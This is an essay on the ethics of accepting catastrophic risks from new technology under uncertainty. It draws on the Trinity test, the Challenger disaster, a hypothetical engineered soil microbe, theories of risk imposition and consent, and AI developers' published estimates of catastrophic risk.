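# The ethics of accepting catastrophic risks from new technology when much is unknown

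## What it means to accept a catastrophic risk that is only partly understood

Some technologies offer large benefits but also carry a chance of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of tens of millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction. Nuclear power, particle colliders, ozone-destroying chemicals, schemes for cooling the planet and artificial intelligence have all raised this worry. Usually nobody can state the chance with much confidence, partly because nobody has thought of some of the ways the technology could fail. Somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead, and the ethics of catastrophic risk is about what would make that decision acceptable. A small group of physicists faced an early version of this question while building the first atomic bomb, which they tested in July 1945 under the code name Trinity.

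### The Trinity test

At a planning meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could set off a reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. Teller wondered whether that energy might heat the next layer of air enough to make more nuclei fuse, so that the reaction kept spreading. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with a superior, Arthur Compton. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's later recollection that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance.

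A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Electrons in the hot air emit X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. If this loss exceeds the heating at every temperature, the fire dies wherever it starts. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists*, Hans Bethe, who would later lead the theorists at Los Alamos, had ruled out ignition by calculation in July 1942.

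Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Bethe did his calculation without a measurement of how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere without that figure, but they went ahead with the test. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered colleagues a bet on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the officials watching, thought for an instant that it had, because the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

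Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report the following year. They had no measured fusion rate, so they assumed a generous one, and they also assumed that each fusion released the most energy it could. Even with these assumptions, the energy losses exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced temperatures that high. They still thought further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, and they allowed for a remote possibility that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself.

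Bethe had no such reservations. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and recalled being completely certain before the test. His certainty conflicts less with the missing measurement than it seems to, because a generous assumption can stand in for a measurement if it really is generous. In 1945, nobody had been able to check whether it was. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates with a purpose-built accelerator and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and the others had assumed.

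The well-known probability threshold attributed to Compton may never have guided anyone's decision. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would let the project proceed only if the chance of disaster came out below three in a million. Horgan, describing the same article, gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth as large. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes match his memoir, published three years earlier. Bethe denied that there had ever been a threshold: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

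### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated two things that ordinary speech runs together. Knight kept the word *risk* for chances that somebody can measure and used *uncertainty* for chances that nobody can. Take a bag of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or black in some unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in three, and that is risk. The chance of drawing a yellow one could be anything from zero to two in three, and that is uncertainty. (In phrases like "catastrophic risk" the word keeps its everyday sense and covers both.)

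Someone who had to bet on yellow could still reasonably guess that the chance of winning was one in three, since nothing favours yellow over black. Some hold that there are also situations of *deep uncertainty*, in which nobody can justify even a guess like that. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) gives the example of sending messages to extraterrestrials. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to beam a message at a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away, and others have since aimed messages at closer stars. If extraterrestrials answer, the contact might bring new knowledge, or it might bring slavery or death. Humanity has no earlier contacts from which to estimate the odds, and no symmetry like that between the yellow and black balls. Others reject the category of deep uncertainty, arguing that anyone who sends a message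 is acting as though the odds were good enough, and might as well say what they think the odds are.

In all of these situations the decision-maker can at least list what might happen. *Unawareness* means not having thought of a relevant possibility. Until Teller asked that question in Berkeley, the physicists planning a fission bomb had not considered that it might ignite the atmosphere, so they had made no judgment about how likely that was. By Bethe's account, the question caused great excitement, as one might expect from people who had just learned of a possibility they had missed.

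The possibility they had been missing was an *unknown unknown*, a possible outcome that the decision-maker has not thought of and so cannot list. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase famous at a press briefing in 2002, but American weapons engineers were already using it in the 1960s and had shortened it to "unk-unks". A known unknown is a gap that people can name, such as the fusion rate of nitrogen in 1945, when physicists knew exactly which measurement they lacked. An outcome is an unknown unknown only to particular people, and it stops being one for them as soon as they hear of it. This makes unknown unknowns awkward to reason about, although economists and philosophers have built formal models of unawareness. The remark about some other kind of burning was an informal attempt to reason about one. The people who made it could not describe the process they had in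 mind, but they could see that their list might be incomplete.

New technologies with catastrophic potential tend to sit at the hard end of this range. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why. Actuaries price car insurance from past accidents, but humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to use. Nor can anyone learn by trial and error when a single error might cause extinction. Any estimate therefore has to rest on theory and judgement, and will be partly speculative.

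### The great downside dilemma

Baum's *great downside dilemma* is the choice of whether to use a technology that would greatly improve the human condition if the gamble succeeded but could end civilisation if it failed. Refusing avoids that risk but leaves people living with the harms that the technology would have removed. Without that drawback, the answer would always be to refuse.

Baum explains the dilemma through Russian roulette. Most people would not play one round, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, for a million dollars. But suppose you are broke, have an illness you cannot afford to treat, and may not have many years left. The chance of dying from the shot is still one in six, but the offer looks better because you have less to lose and the money would help you more. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on both the odds and what life would be like without it.

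The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Baum imagines an artificial intelligence with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else if nobody builds it. Abstaining would not be safe either. Baum makes a similar point about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which would become more tempting as global warming worsened. Improving ordinary conditions therefore makes desperate gambles less attractive. There is also no dilemma where a harmless technology would do the same job, and Baum counts bicycles and advanced solar power among the technologies that pose none.

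Baum does not claim to resolve the dilemma in general, and leaves open whether any chance of civilisation perishing could be small enough to accept. Baum also counts the Trinity test as the first historical case, but wrongly suggests that the physicists wrote their cautious report before the test. The comparison with Russian roulette helps explain why people take terrible risks, but it is less useful for judging whether taking them is permissible. The player knows the odds exactly and endangers no one else, whereas developers of a new technology almost never know the odds and can endanger other people.

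### Judging the decision when it is made

That last difference is the starting point for the main claim in this field, which runs as follows.

1. A decision to proceed exposes everyone to the chance of catastrophe, including people who never agreed to it.
2. A good outcome does not show that the decision was right.
3. So those who accept the risk must be able to justify it by what they knew, and could have found out, when they made the decision.

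The first premise describes *risk imposition*, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The Trinity test was an extreme case. If the test had any chance of igniting the atmosphere, people around the world shared that risk with the physicists in New Mexico, but wartime secrecy kept the public from knowing about it. Ord writes that it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide for humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough. The Future of Humanity Institute notes that people not yet born have even less of a voice.

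The second premise is easy to accept for roulette. Five in six players win the million dollars, but their winning doesn't show that playing was wise. People resist the premise more when the subject is technology, because outcomes are evidence. More than 2,000 nuclear explosions have followed Trinity, including a Soviet test of about 50 megatons in 1961, and none has ignited the atmosphere. Together with the Oak Ridge measurements, this record strongly supports Bethe on the physics. But all of that evidence came after the decision, so it cannot have justified it. The historical record is also biased on extinction, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

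The 1954 Castle Bravo test gives a further reason not to read too much into the good outcome. American scientists expected the hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. Ord takes this as a sign that a major error in the ignition calculation was more likely than anyone should have tolerated with the whole world at stake. The parallel is imperfect, because the Bravo team was trying to predict a yield, whereas Teller and the others were deliberately exaggerating every danger. Still, the Bravo team's error was to leave out a reaction, and exaggerating the reactions included in a calculation does not protect against one that was left out.

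Judged this way, the scientists behind the Trinity test did rather well on the physics and much worse on procedure. They took a strange idea seriously, put some of their best people on it at once, and had a sound argument with a comfortable margin of safety. But no outsider reviewed the calculations, and the people doing them badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. Ord suggests that, even in wartime, they could have remedied this by assigning one team to make the strongest case against proceeding and another group of physicists to work through the problem independently.

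### A soil microbe

Trinity has drawbacks as a test case because its benefits are still disputed and everybody knows how it ended. An invented example avoids both problems.

Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse the release of an engineered soil microbe. The microbe would raise harvests, and the extra food would save 10 million lives over 20 years. No safer programme would save the same people, so the choice is a true downside dilemma. The world has 8 billion people, and the scientists who wrote the microbe's safety report estimate a 1 in a million chance that it causes human extinction.

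Suppose a new technology would save 10 million lives but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives 8,000 expected deaths against 10 million lives saved. A regulator who goes by expected value will therefore approve the technology, but one who puts precaution first may well refuse.

Both would be relying on the figure of 1 in a million. Unlike the chance of drawing a red ball from the bag, that figure comes from a *safety argument*, the reasoning and calculation offered to show that a technology's risk is small enough. No one has measured the risk by releasing the microbe many times and counting the disasters. Some of the argument depends on things the scientists know they have not measured, such as how often the microbe would pass its altered genes to wild bacteria. Some of it depends on questions where any number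 would be hard to defend, such as how governments would behave if crops began to fail on several continents at once. And the scientists could assess only the routes to disaster they had thought of.

The regulator could ask for more research, but delay does harm too. Ten million lives saved over 20 years is nearly 1,400 a day. If waiting only postpones the benefit, another year of tests will mean half a million deaths that the technology would have prevented.

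## Why exposing people to a risk needs a justification even if no harm follows

Suppose the regulator approves the soil microbe and no disaster follows. Nobody is harmed, yet many people would feel that the regulator owed them a justification for exposing them to the risk. It is hard to explain why they would be owed a justification, or what would count as one.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

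The simplest explanation would be that exposure to a risk is already a harm. Philosophers and legal scholars still disagree about this, as *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) notes in a discussion of the damage that forecasts can do. People pay to get rid of risks, and a house below a cracked dam sells for less even in years when the dam holds, which supports the idea. But someone who never learned of a danger and came through it unhurt doesn't seem to have lost anything. Whether the microbe can cause extinction also depends largely on biological facts that are already fixed, so "1 in a million" mostly describes how much the scientists know. It would be strange if gaps in their knowledge could harm a person who never heard of the risk.

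Other writers say that imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them, much as reading someone's diary wrongs them even if they never find out. *Dominating Risk Impositions* discusses four such accounts and defends a fifth. According to one of them, John Oberdiek's, people lose autonomy. Imposing a risk is like setting a trap on ground that someone crosses, which leaves them fewer safe routes even if they never step in it. That comparison suits local risks better than global ones, since the microbe would leave everyone's choices unchanged until it went wrong.

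On the article's own account, someone who imposes a risk on other people treats them in a dominating way. In political philosophy, one party dominates another when it has power over them that they cannot control, even if it uses that power kindly. This account fits the Trinity test well, because wartime secrecy would have left outsiders powerless however good the physics was. But it makes the wrong depend on how the decision was made, so it gives little guidance on how much risk a properly accountable regulator may impose.

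### Why the usual moral theories struggle with risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher in Stockholm, attributes the difficulty to how moral philosophers built their theories. They assumed that people know what their actions will bring about, and left uncertainty to decision theorists. Hansson asks what each moral theory implies about an action that only might have a bad result.

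If the right not to be killed includes a right against every action that might kill you, nobody may drive a car in your town. A theory of rights could permit driving by setting a threshold below which a risk is too small to violate anyone's rights, but Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights, saw in 1974 that such a threshold is hard to justify. In Nozick's tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the theory has no lower limit on the size of a harm, and it is hard to see how it could set a lower limit on the probability of one. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a large harm is different from a slight harm. Even so, the theory provides no way to determine the threshold, so the number has to come from outside it.

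Adding up expected harm avoids that problem, because small probabilities count for little. But the total doesn't depend on who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman can go in at once, with a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion just after fixing the leak. Alternatively, the factory can vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman in has the lower expected death toll, 0.9 against 10. Hansson claims only that a rational decision-maker could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

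A more ordinary case is a polluting factory whose benefits to Sweden as a whole exceed the damage to health. The people who live next door suffer all the damage but get only a small share of the benefits. This unequal distribution doesn't affect the result of a standard risk-benefit analysis.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson then starts from the opposite assumption, that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Other considerations can override this right, and Hansson tries to work out when they do by proposing a condition for exposing someone to a risk, finding a fault in it and trying again.

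1. *A greater benefit outweighs the risk.* This permits exposing one person for the sake of another, as with the factory's neighbours.
2. *A greater benefit to the exposed person outweighs the risk.* This would stop almost all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for you.
3. *Either condition 2 holds, or several people run the same risk under a system from which the exposed person gains overall.* Drivers can now accept danger from each other. But people can only swap like for like.
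4. *The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* Now you can put up with fumes from a factory whose products you never buy, while somebody far away puts up with fumes from one whose products you do.
5. *The system is also equitable.* Without this, a society could give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society altogether.

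Hansson proposes the last condition, that a person's exposure to a risk must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". The decision-maker then has to explain why this particular person may be exposed to the risk, not just defend the risk in the abstract.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, applies the proposal to a case similar to the microbe example and favours it over maximising expected utility. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory could kill people in countries that would never receive the resulting vaccines. The exchange would be fair to them only if they got something in return for the risk.

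Hansson calls the proposal preliminary. If the "system" is large enough, a government can defend almost any single risk by saying that people gain somewhere else. The proposal is also hard to apply. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* argues that accounts which depend on a figure for each person's risk give well-intentioned people no practical guidance. Hansson's test doesn't demand exact figures, but someone still has to judge whether each person benefits overall, and for a technology whose dangers are partly unknown, that judgement may be little better than a guess.

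### Consent

Consent can justify a risk that one person imposes on another, as when a surgeon operates on a patient. But Hansson points out that a rule requiring actual consent from everyone exposed to a risk would give everybody a veto over everybody else. You could stop me driving, I could stop you heating your house with coal, and the result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates".

Consent may not be sufficient either. Research ethics limits the risks that even informed adult volunteers may accept, and *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* defends such limits. If a volunteer's consent is not always enough to justify the risks of a clinical trial, a majority vote is unlikely to be enough to justify a risk of extinction.

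The usual fallback is hypothetical consent, meaning what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson objects that reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls had them protect the worst-off position, while Harsanyi had them maximise average utility. If everyone agrees because the philosopher has given them all the same attitude to risk, the conclusion rests on that attitude and their agreement adds no support. Hansson knows of no one who has shown that people with different attitudes would still agree.

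### Contractualism before and after the fact

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, a principle must be justifiable to each person separately, and an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists test this by comparing individual complaints one at a time, without adding them together, so a million mild headaches never outweigh a death. Under risk, the strength of a complaint depends on when it is measured, and contractualists have split into two camps over the timing.

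In a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of none. The second vaccine is better for every child *ex ante*, that is, judged by each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. But it leaves about 1,000 children dead, and *ex post*, judged by what happens to them in the end, each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

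Most people choose the second vaccine, which favours the ex ante view. But the same reasoning seems to permit a policy of picking a few citizens by lot and killing them in medical experiments that save far more people. The policy raises everyone's chance of a long life, so nobody has a complaint before the draw. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge ex post. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why someone injured by a socially useful risk should be compensated, as we normally think they should. On that view, the only complaint that matters is the one before the event, and the policy has already answered it.

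The ex post view, by contrast, seems too restrictive. Over enough flights, a falling aircraft will kill someone on the ground, and that person's complaint outweighs any passenger's convenience, so the view appears to prohibit all flying. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as viable while admitting that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities.

In a third version, Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discounts a complaint when the harm is objectively unlikely, but not when it only seems unlikely because of somebody's ignorance. In Bethe's case, the physics either allowed the atmosphere to ignite or it didn't. If the microbe is like that, then most of the 1 in a million reflects ignorance, and on Steuwer's view it does little to weaken anyone's complaint. This gives people stronger protection, but it leaves the regulator unsure how to act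 when nobody knows the objective chance.

### Risks that no single person creates

In the cases so far, there was somebody to complain about, but often there is nobody. No one who bought an aerosol deodorant in 1970 measurably thinned the ozone layer, and buying one was not wrong in itself. The philosopher Aaron James has written about such *systemic risks*, which come from many connected actions, each permissible on its own and each a negligible cause of the danger. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) discusses his view.

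On James's view, people who have good reason to take part in the practice share a responsibility to ensure that its risks are well regulated and fairly distributed. Fairness requires them to take whatever precautions are reasonably available, so that each risk-bearer can expect to benefit on balance. If they take none, the risk-bearers have a complaint against the arrangement but not against any particular buyer of deodorant, so examining each person's conduct separately would not reveal the wrong.

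This resembles Hansson's fair exchange, with the duty placed on the group. Each person's balance is again difficult to work out, and more so here because systemic risks are hard to predict. It also works only where the group has some way of acting together, such as a government or a treaty. Where the group has none, its responsibility presumably includes creating one.

### When the harm is global and permanent

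Most of these arguments developed from cases involving traffic, factories and vaccines. Some depend on features of those cases that are absent when the harm is extinction.

One such feature is that people can avoid the risk. A person who dislikes the risks of flying can take the train, and the factory's neighbours can sometimes move. But nobody can avoid an engineered microbe that spreads through the world's soil.

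The possibility of compensation also makes some risks easier to accept. For example, a court can order a factory to pay its neighbours if it harms them. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so the risk has to be fully justified beforehand. This also means that it doesn't matter here whether ex ante contractualism can explain why compensation is owed, which is otherwise a problem for the theory.

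Drivers also expose each other to similar risks thousands of times, so the exchange has a chance to even out. Extinction would end any such exchange, leaving the losers no later chance to benefit.

People who do not exist yet cannot consent to a risk. Medical researchers face a smaller version of this problem with children, who cannot give informed consent, and *Does benefit justify research with children?* treats it as one case of the general question of imposing risk without consent. Research guidelines often use the idea of "minimal risk", meaning no more risk than people ordinarily meet in daily life. Applying that standard to future generations would rest on a weak parallel, because they have nobody who can refuse on their behalf, as a child's parents usually can.

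Any theory that justifies actions to individuals faces a deeper difficulty. If the microbe wipes out humanity in 2040, children born between the release and the disaster have a complaint, but the people who would have been born afterwards never exist, so they can't have one. Many people would say that losing those later generations is the worst thing about extinction.

Looking only at each individual's odds also misses the difference between scattered deaths and simultaneous ones. A product that killed 8,000 random people for certain would give each person on Earth a one in a million chance of dying, as the microbe does. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a safety estimate for particle colliders that put the chance of catastrophe at no more than about 1 in 50 million, roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. With 6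 billion people at risk, that upper limit comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that if it would be unacceptable for the experiment to kill 120 people for certain, the risk is unacceptable too, and probably more so, because people are rightly averse to losing everything at once.

### Two versions of the microbe

If everyone is equally likely to benefit, the microbe's 10 million saved lives give each of the 8 billion people alive a 1 in 800 chance of being saved. The microbe also exposes each of them to a 1 in a million chance of dying in an extinction. On these figures, it is 1,250 times as likely to save a given person as to kill them.

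Suppose the extra food reaches only 800 million people. Each of them has a 1.25 per cent chance of being saved, and the other 7.2 billion face only the risk. The totals are the same as before, so an analysis that only adds up lives gives the same result for both versions. The other positions divide as follows.

| Position | Benefit spread over everyone | Benefit reaches 800 million |
|---|---|---|
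| Actual consent | Refuse, since one objector is enough | Refuse |
| Hypothetical consent | Approve, if people consider only their own prospects | Approve if people don't know which group they are in; otherwise most would refuse |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Approve, if the wider system is fair | Refuse, unless the 7.2 billion gain from a fair system in other ways |
| Ex ante contractualism | Approve | Approve |
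| Ex post contractualism | Depends on how it treats victims who will probably never exist | The same |

The second row shows how much hypothetical consent depends on people not knowing which group they belong to. Someone who doesn't know has a one in ten chance of being among the 800 million who face a 1.25 per cent risk, so from their point of view the risk is 0.125 per cent, the same as in the first version.

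Ex ante contractualists don't object to the second version, even though it gives 7.2 billion people a risk and no benefit, because they look for the strongest individual claim. A hungry person would lose a 1.25 per cent chance of survival if the regulator refused, and a well-fed one would take on a 0.0001 per cent chance of death if it approved. The hungry person's claim is 12,500 times stronger, and the number of people on the other side is irrelevant. A stricter ex ante rule, which would allow a risky activity only if nobody could expect to be worse off, would block the second version.

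The regulator could try to satisfy the stricter rule by paying people in advance. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the US Department of Transportation's value for a statistical life as $9.4 million. At that rate, a one in a million risk is worth $9.40, and paying 7.2 billion people would cost about $68 billion, or $6,800 for each life saved. That is cheap, but it is a bit absurd as an answer to someone who doesn't want anyone to gamble with humanity. The article also warns that the figure is for setting safety priorities and does not entitle anyone to kill people in exchange for payment.

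Ex post contractualists have trouble with both versions for the same reason. In traffic it is practically certain that somebody will die, so there will be a victim with a complaint. The microbe will almost certainly have no victims, but if it has any, everyone will be one. If ex post contractualists give these possible victims full weight, their deaths count as much as the certain deaths of people who go without food, and the comparison is tied. Discounting the possible deaths because they are improbable would favour release, but it relies on the reasoning that the ex post view was meant to avoid.

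Hansson's test seems the most useful to a regulator here because it depends on something that somebody could investigate, namely what the 7.2 billion get from the arrangement. They might get quite a lot. If the 800 million are poor, they may have lived for decades with the effects of other people's emissions, and under a fair system they could well be owed the microbe. But somebody would have to show this, and it would still leave out future people.

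### Developers who expect a chance of catastrophe and continue

Artificial intelligence makes the question less hypothetical, because some of the people building it have said publicly that it might destroy civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of their remarks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, and he repeated the upper figure in September 2025. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017.

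AI researchers as well as company heads give such estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Others put the probability far lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as under 0.01 per cent. A developer who believes the higher figures and keeps building AI has more to justify than one who sincerely agrees with LeCun.

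Amodei's phrase covers disasters short of extinction, so a cautious reading might treat only a tenth of a 10 per cent risk as a risk of everyone dying. Each living person would then face a 1 in 100 risk of dying in such a disaster, still 10,000 times the risk from the microbe.

The most common defence of building a risky technology is that somebody else would build it anyway. Musk has indicated that he takes part for this reason. Amodei argued more fully in January 2026 that if one company held back, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and that if the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. If that is right, a developer that stops protects nobody, and one that takes more care than its rivals may make everyone a little safer by continuing.

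The argument that others would continue has some force, but it isn't enough by itself. The developer also has to show that its own participation lowers the total risk, when another well-funded competitor may also make the others hurry. The leading AI companies are few and large, so none of them can claim, like the buyer of an aerosol can, that its contribution is negligible. James's account is still relevant, because each company can be right that stopping alone would achieve little while together they are running a risk that they could reduce. On that account, they owe the rest of us a serious effort to get common precautions in place. *An International Agreement* accordingly argues for coordination that covers all the relevant companies and governments. The defence that others would continue is weaker still for a regulator, which could also stop many of the other firms, though it keeps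 most of its force for rivals abroad.

The other defence is that the benefits are enormous. The investor Marc Andreessen made a strong version of this argument in 2023, in a passage quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventable deaths that result are a form of murder. Delay can lead to deaths, as it does in the case of the microbe. But Andreessen counts only those deaths. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent must also count the deaths a catastrophe would cause. If failing to save people is murder, then knowingly taking a 10 per cent chance of killing them is also a grave wrong.

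An appeal to rights alone doesn't settle the matter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, starts from the right to life, but it also cites UNESCO, which encourages states to use AI to protect that right by improving health.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) objects that the debate about making AI safe assumes that someone should build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. It does not call for a ban, but it holds that developers must show that the risks are manageable and that their opponents need not show the reverse. Hansson's approach has a similar result, because it requires justifying the risk to the people exposed. But assigning the burden of proof only settles who must make the case, and "manageable" could mean almost anything.

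*Away from Trolley Problems* also reproduces Hansson's questions about the roles people have in a risky decision. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? Do those people have all the relevant information, and do they have any part in the choice? AI companies plainly benefit. Surgeons also benefit from procedures that put patients at risk, and people don't object to that, but surgeons ask for patients' consent first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, found no evidence that one leading developer had asked the public what level of risk it would accept.

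### What risks the public would accept

In a 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying (Noetel 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). The "4,000 times" in the title compares forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened with a count of real air accidents, so it deserves less weight than the trade-offs respondents were willing to make. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A majority would support even a 50-year delay.

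Respondents to the survey also considered a bargain in which AI would solve climate change and add 20 years to human life, at a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Half refused it. This is puzzling if they considered only their own interests. Someone with 40 years left to live, who assumed that a catastrophe would kill them immediately, would lose less than half a year of life on average and gain almost 20. Perhaps those who refused did not believe in the benefits, cared about what would happen to everyone else, or objected to the gamble itself. Whatever their reason, their answers count against inferring people's consent from their personal odds, as the hypothetical-consent argument for the microbe does.

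*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. This low ranking does not show that voters accept the risk. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed Americans that June and July, 68 per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said too much.

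Figures like these support calls for democratic control of AI, but they are not consent, even from the half of the Australian respondents who did not reject the trade. A person who would take a 1 per cent risk for 20 more years of life has agreed to a trade in which the extra years are guaranteed. No developer can guarantee the benefits of AI, and several put the risk well above 1 per cent.

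## Deciding which warnings to take seriously, and how institutions have dismissed them

Before the regulator can weigh the dangers of the soil microbe, somebody has to decide which dangers to investigate. Suppose a retired botanist writes that the microbe might lock up the nitrogen in every soil on Earth. The letter contains no data, nobody at the agency has heard of such a process, and forty more letters are waiting. Investigating them all would take staff away from risks they are already studying, and might delay a release that would save nearly 1,400 lives a day. But if the botanist is right, ignoring the letter could lead to human extinction.

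### A lower bar for a bigger disaster

The philosopher Huw Price proposes the rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) hopes the slogan in the title will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people can hold editors and officials to the rule.

Suppose that checking the botanist's claim would certainly settle it but would delay the microbe by ten days, and that about 14,000 people would die because of the delay. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the botanist is right, multiplied by the number of deaths the botanist predicts, is more than 14,000. If the botanist had warned of a famine that would kill 8 million people, that chance would have to be above 1 in 570. Because the botanist warns of the death of all 8 billion, any chance above 1 in 570,000 is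 enough. If the staff can check the claim while other tests are running anyway, checking adds no delay, and a much smaller chance is enough to justify it.

On this reading of the rule, taking a warning seriously means investigating it, and the investigation may show that the warning is unfounded, as Bethe's calculations did for the burning atmosphere. Price sometimes conflates whether to investigate a warning with how much risk to accept. To find a figure for AI, he starts from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. He offers the resulting rate, roughly one accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is shaky because an airliner carries only a few hundred people. If the acceptable risk fell in proportion to the number of deaths,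 the limit for AI would be tens of millions of times lower. It is also unclear what would count as one "flight" of a technology that people use continuously.

The rule also changes who has to prove what. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home one person who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. In each case, the side whose error would do more harm has to meet the higher standard of proof.

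That standard is very hard to meet when extinction is at stake. If the bar is 1 in 10 million, someone who is 99 per cent sure that a warning is mistaken still has 100,000 times too much doubt to justify ignoring it. A sceptic can therefore be wrong to dismiss a warning even when the disaster probably won't happen. Price thinks that anyone who finds this unfair has not understood risk management.

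Price concedes that a rule like this could prohibit almost anything if the imagined disaster were big enough (philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging). In practice, he would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. That helps with the botanist's letter, which the agency could show to a soil chemist within the week, but it helps less when experts disagree or when a danger is so new that nobody is an expert on it.

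### The Challenger launch

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets after a freezing night. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier in a memo that predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order".

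The day before the launch, Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. At first their managers agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials on the conference call objected. One said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then put on what Boisjoly and a colleague later called their "management hats" and overruled the engineers.

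NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years before expecting to lose one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the inquiry, asked NASA's engineers and found that they put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were about right.

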